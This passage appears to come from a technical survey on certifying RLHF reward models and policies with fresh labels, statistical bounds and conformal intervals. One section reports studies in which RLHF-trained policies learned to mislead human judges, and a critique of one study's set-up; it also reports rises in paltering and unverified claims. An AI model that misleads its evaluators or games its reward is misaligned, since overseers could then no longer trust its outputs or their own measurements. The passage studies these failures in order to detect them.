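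For reinforcement learning, the link is much weaker. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after RLHF. This correlation may partly reflect noise, since the top models have similar scores. But it does show that a leaderboard can stop being informative when developers use it to choose among the leading candidates. Malik and colleagues still regard high accuracy as a prerequisite for good RLHF results. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model in their own setup instead of using the finished model.

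Part of the problem is that a benchmark uses a fixed set of responses. If those responses were drawn from the reference policy, the reward model in the opening example would do almost perfectly. Different models may also have different blind spots. According to *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that reward models trained on the same preference data still inherit different values from pretraining, and that ensembles whose members share pretraining make correlated errors. The paper suggests that a policy with the same pretraining as its reward model might be able to exploit the shared blind spots, but doesn't test this.

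Some researchers now evaluate reward models by the policies they produce. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write out their verdicts instead of assigning a number. It trains policies on those verdicts and ranks the policies in head-to-head comparisons. This tests the outcome developers care about, but the ranking depends on which evaluator judges the comparisons, and each result applies only to the policy and training method used to obtain it.

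## What can fresh labels on the policy's own outputs certify?

Benchmarks go out of date because their responses stay the same while the policy changes. A developer can instead finish optimising the policy, freeze it, sample its responses to new prompts and ask people to judge them. These labels come from the distribution where the policy will be used, so the held-out bound applies there without a coverage coefficient. With 5,000 independent labels, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.7 percentage points, whether the policy is 0.1 or 80 nats from the reference policy.

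Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for policies trained with a checking program. Take m′ prompts from a new distribution and sample n′ answers to each. For any model *h* chosen without using those prompts, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathcal R_{\text{new}}(h) \;\ge\; \hat{\mathcal R}_{\text{new}}(h) - \Delta\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}}$$

where Δ is again the range of the reward. Unlike their bound on the training prompts, this one doesn't charge for the model's description length, because the model is fixed before anyone draws the new prompts.

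With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the margin is 2.4 points. The theorem is a held-out test with no prior or posterior, although the paper calls it a PAC-Bayes bound. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality once to the prompts and once to the sampled answers, but the second application is unnecessary. For a fixed model, the average rewards on the prompts are independent and lie within the reward's range, so applying the inequality once to the 4,096 averages gives a margin of 1.9 points.

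Extra answers to the same prompts are a poor substitute for extra prompts. With 100 prompts, the simpler bound has a margin of 12.2 points however many answers the developer samples. Tang and colleagues note that in RLHF, too, even a perfect estimate for each prompt can't compensate for having too few prompts.

The theorem also requires a way to judge answers in the new domain. Zhu and colleagues assume that the checker works on any new prompt and answer. This is reasonable for equations, unit tests and database queries, but people usually have to judge tact or medical advice.

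### Twelve transfers between domains

Zhu and colleagues tested the policy from each of their four domains on the other three. All twelve bounds were nonvacuous, and nine exceeded the base model's accuracy in the new domain. The largest improvement was for the mathematics policy on general knowledge, where the guaranteed accuracy was 25.9 points above the base model's. Both checkers look for the answer in a box, so some of this gain may come from learning the format.

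The worst result was for the database policy on mathematics, where the bound was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy. The bound subtracts a 2.4-point margin from the policy's measured accuracy, so the measured accuracy was only about 1.6 points below the base model's. A bound can also be nonvacuous and still guarantee little. Random guessing would almost never produce a correct database query, so even a low guaranteed accuracy beats chance, and no policy from another domain had a guaranteed accuracy above 13% on these queries.

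### What to ask the labellers

Labellers can compare two of the policy's own responses to estimate how often the reward model ranks such pairs wrongly. They can also compare a response from the new policy with one from the reference policy. The second comparison doesn't test the reward model, but it is more useful for deciding whether to deploy the policy. If labellers prefer the new policy's response on 60% of 5,000 prompts, its true win rate is at least 58.3% with 95% confidence.

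The previous section's opening example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Optimisation turned a rare, worthless response into the policy's usual answer, which made the reward model's worst error easy to find. The new policy would lose about 96% of comparisons with the reference policy, so ten labels would almost certainly expose the problem. Comparing the new policy's responses with one another would be less useful, because in 92% of pairs both would be worthless.

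A win rate has its own blind spot. A policy could win 60% of comparisons by small margins and lose the other 40% badly.

### Choosing the best of 100 checkpoints

If a developer tests 100 saved versions of a reward model on the same 5,000 labelled pairs and keeps the best, correcting for that choice widens the margin of error from 1.7 percentage points to 2.8.

Choosing among 100 policies takes many more labels, because each policy writes its own responses. Giving every policy 5,000 labels would take 500,000. Screening them with 100 labels each and then collecting 5,000 new labels on the winner takes only 15,000. The margin returns to 1.7 points because the final labels weren't used to choose the winner.

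The correction is harder when test results influence what the developer trains next. Suppose the developer tests 20 new versions in turn and learns only whether each one beat the last. If everything else about the process is fixed in advance, these results can lead to at most about two million different models. Correcting for all of them gives a margin of 4.2 points on 5,000 labels. If the developer reads the individual mistakes and changes the training data in response, there are too many possible models to count this way.

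### After another round of training

A certificate covers only the policy that produced the labelled responses. If training continues, it no longer applies, but after a very small update the bound on the rate of bad responses can be extended to the new policy with a limited increase. By Pinsker's inequality, an update with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per response adds at most 2.2 percentage points to the bound, and one of 0.02 nats adds at most 10. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for controllers of physical systems. A safety threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, so the method adds an allowance for how much the next policy can change the results.

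After a larger update, the developer needs new labels. To keep the whole series of certificates at 95% confidence, the developer can give the *k*-th certificate a failure probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), since these probabilities add up to 0.05. The margin for the tenth policy, with 5,000 labels of its own, is then 2.8 points.

Developers like to look at results as they arrive, but if they repeatedly compute an ordinary 95% bound and stop when it looks good, the chance of a false certificate rises above 5%. Anytime-valid testing keeps that chance to at most 5% whenever they stop. For example, to show that a reward model beats a coin flip on the policy's pairs, a developer can start with a stake of 1, multiplying it by 1.4 each time the model agrees with the labeller and by 0.6 each time it doesn't. If the model's error rate were 50% or more, the stake would not grow on average. By Ville's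 inequality, which extends Markov's to a whole sequence of results, it would then have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A model with a 30% error rate typically reaches 20 after about 40 labels.

The test remains valid if the policy changes partway through, but reaching 20 then shows only that the error rate was below 50% at some stage. A martingale bound of the kind used for language-model tokens can give an upper limit on the average error over all stages, but that average can stay low after a recent decline. If the reward model errs on 10% of the first 9,000 pairs and on half of the next 1,000, its average error is 14%, though it is now no better than a coin flip on the current policy's outputs. Neither method covers the next policy's outputs.

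The prompts can also change while the policy stays the same. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests monitoring for such changes with conformal martingales, a related kind of sequential test. An alarm would show that the certificate may be out of date, but renewing it would still require labels.

### Failures too rare to sample

An average error rate helps little when a single failure could be very harmful. If a policy fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *m* independent responses is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on *p* of about 3/m. Seeing no failures in 3,000 responses therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.1%, much tighter than the 2.2% that Hoeffding's inequality would give. But a policy that writes a million responses a day could still fail 1,000 times a day at that rate.

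Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million labelled responses with no failures. If one response fails, the total needed rises to 4.7 million. Human labelling is rarely practical at that scale.

Certifying a policy still takes fewer fresh labels than labels on the reference policy's responses. Best-of-64 selection can make a response up to 64 times as likely, so a 0.1% limit on the reference policy's rate of bad responses becomes 6.4% after selection. Certifying a 0.1% limit after selection would take 192,000 clean responses from the reference policy, but only 3,000 from best-of-64 itself. The developer has to generate 192,000 responses either way, but with fresh labels people need to read only the 3,000 that the reward model selects.

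Developers can look for rare failures more efficiently by writing prompts designed to provoke them. Any failure they find is evidence of a problem, but if they find none, the 3/m formula doesn't apply, because the prompts weren't a random sample of those in use.

### When the policy misleads the labeller

All these bounds concern the labeller's verdict. People who judge the reference policy's responses accurately may still misjudge the optimised policy's responses, because optimisation selects for responses that labellers tend to approve.

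Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the policies with RLHF or a similar procedure, then asked people to judge 250 problems per task. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

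| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. A developer who relied on these judges' verdicts would have measured a mostly false improvement, and collecting more labels would only have made that measurement more precise. In the first case, the judges were less accurate than chance after training.

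However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the training set-up. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the question-answering examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. Under these conditions, the policy could learn to give convincing answers but could hardly learn to give correct ones. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

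The replicators repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the human study. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original numbers are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads labellers. But the numbers show that human verdicts can get much worse when a policy learns to persuade people without learning to do the task. This could also happen when a task is too hard for the policy.

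*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different method. On its Marketplace benchmark, RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. Unverified claims rose by 55.6% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 57.8%. On a political neutrality benchmark, both rose by only about 4%.

The natural remedy is to collect better labels, even if there are fewer of them. Five thousand quick verdicts give a margin of 1.7 points on what hurried people approve of, while 500 verdicts from experts with enough time give a margin of 5.5 points on something closer to the true reward. Undetected errors also raise the upper bound on rare failures. If labellers miss 65% of failures, seeing none in 3,000 responses bounds the actual rate at 0.29% rather than 0.1%. That calculation requires knowing how often labellers miss this particular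 policy's failures.

### Conformal intervals for reward scores

The bounds so far limit an average. Conformal prediction instead gives each response its own interval, which should contain the rating a person would give that response. The simplest version takes a finished reward model and a separate calibration set of *n* responses with human ratings.

1. For each calibration response, compute the distance between the model's score and the human rating.
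2. Sort these distances and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*. With 999 responses and α = 10%, it is the 900th smallest.
3. For a new response with score *r*, report the interval from r − q to r + q.

The interval contains the new rating with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration responses and the new one is equally likely. The new distance is then equally likely to take any place in the sorted list, so it falls among the first 900 of 1,000 places at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds however bad the reward model is, although a bad one will have wide intervals. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) applies a one-sided version to process reward models, which score the steps of an answer. A one-sided interval gives a lower limit on the rating, which suits a certificate better.

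Optimisation breaks exchangeability, which can severely reduce how often the intervals contain the true reward. In the example with one overrated response, the scores are exact for 99.9% of the reference policy's responses, so *q* would be zero with a typical calibration set. The intervals would then contain the true reward for 99.9% of the reference policy's responses but only 4.3% of the optimised policy's.

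*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds conformal intervals into a reward model. The model predicts a range of quantiles for each rating, and a calibration set determines how many of them the interval spans. During policy training, responses with wide intervals would have less influence. The conformal guarantee assumes that the policy's responses are exchangeable with the calibration data, which come from the training distribution. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift during optimisation may make the intervals less reliable.

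The paper's experiments use ordinary test data and compare methods by their prediction error on the half of the test set where each is most confident. On UltraFeedback, the paper's method had a mean squared error of 0.383, compared with 1.481 on a random half for a model without uncertainty estimates. The intervals therefore help identify unreliable scores on familiar data. The paper leaves broader tests of policy training for future work, so it doesn't show how well the intervals work once a policy has learned to exploit the reward model.

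Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, construct intervals for differences in true reward, which nobody observes. They first find which preference labels are plausible for a pair, then keep every reward difference that would make those labels likely enough under the Bradley–Terry formula. If both labels are plausible, as they often are with noisy preferences, every reward difference remains possible. The true difference falls outside the set with probability at most

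$$\alpha\Big(1+\frac{\Delta_{\text{BT}}}{\gamma}\Big)$$

where γ is the failure rate allowed for the predicted labels, and Δ_BT measures how far real preferences depart from the formula on average. With α = 10% and γ = 5%, a departure of 5 points doubles the failure rate to 20%, and one of 45 points makes the guarantee vacuous. In an experiment with rankings of six responses, the resulting policy's pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, so it doesn't extend to responses from a policy that has moved away.

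Other recent work uses uncertainty estimates mainly for training or evaluation. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) gives more weight to preference data that a conformal method rates as reliable, and *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that output upper and lower confidence limits with each score.

### Correcting the intervals for a shift

Weighted conformal prediction allows the distribution of responses to change, provided people would still rate any given response the same way. The calibration responses and the new response each get a weight equal to their probability under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. One then sorts the distances as before, but adds up weights instead of counting responses, and treats the new response's distance as infinite.

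If the new response's weight exceeds a fraction α of the total, the interval is infinite. With 1,000 calibration responses whose weights average one, and α = 10%, this happens when the new response has become more than 111 times as likely. At a KL divergence of ten nats, the policy's own responses have become 22,000 times as likely on geometric average. The method is then still valid, but it typically gives an infinite interval, which is as uninformative as a vacuous bound.

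Prinster and colleagues turn the problem around. They use old labels to decide how far the policy may move. Starting from a policy π₀ with an acceptable risk, they cap the optimised policy π at a multiple *b* of it:

$$\pi_b(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi(y \mid x),\; b\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$$

The procedure starts with a small *b* and gradually raises it. At each step, it estimates the capped policy's risk by reweighting the old labels and adding an allowance for a worst-case new response. It stops before this estimate exceeds the chosen limit. Picking the most aggressive policy that appears safe would favour policies whose estimated risk was too low by chance.

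For RLHF, the old labels could record whether people found the reference policy's responses acceptable. If the capped policy made no response more than ten times as likely, 5,000 old labels would be at least about as informative as 500 new ones. In the paper's test, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated design problem. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the problem's constraints. The method kept violations under control, and moderate limits slightly improved the best designs.

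The guarantee limits the average risk over possible calibration sets, with an added term for how much the chosen cap depends on any single example. An average risk of 10% could mean no risk for four calibration sets in five and a 50% risk for the fifth. The theorem also uses exact weights that involve every possible ordering of the data, but the researchers have to approximate those weights. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to control the risk for the particular data at hand. They add a safety margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate among all candidate policies. But they have to estimate that margin too, so their guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of rounds grows.

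### Estimates without new labels

Estimating accuracy on the policy's outputs without collecting human labels would be cheaper. One method averages the reward model's confidence, using its Bradley–Terry probabilities. Another trains several reward models and checks how often they agree.

No such method can provide a guarantee without assumptions. If a reward model ranks 90% of the policy's pairs correctly, reversing the true preference on every pair would lower its accuracy to 10% without changing the responses, the scores or the agreement between models. Any estimate computed from these would be the same in both cases, so it would be off by at least 40 percentage points in one of them.

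A complete reversal is implausible, and a reasonable assumption can exclude it. Suppose three reward models are equally accurate, do better than chance, and make independent errors. If each has accuracy *a*, any two of them agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Without any labels, 68% agreement then implies 80% accuracy, and 90% agreement implies 94.7%. But if the models share errors, high agreement is compatible with almost any accuracy, as in the earlier domain-adaptation example.

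Independence is especially doubtful for reward models that share pretraining, and optimising a policy against their average score selects for the errors they have in common.

Agreement is still useful for deciding which pairs to label. In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, an ensemble of reward models had a mean squared error of 0.473 on the half of UltraFeedback's test set where its members were most certain, and 1.481 on the random half. A developer could label every pair on which the models disagree and a random tenth of the rest, counting each label from the second group ten times. This estimate is unbiased whether or not the models' errors are independent. But the developer can't skip the pairs on which the models agree, because any mistake they all share appears only there.
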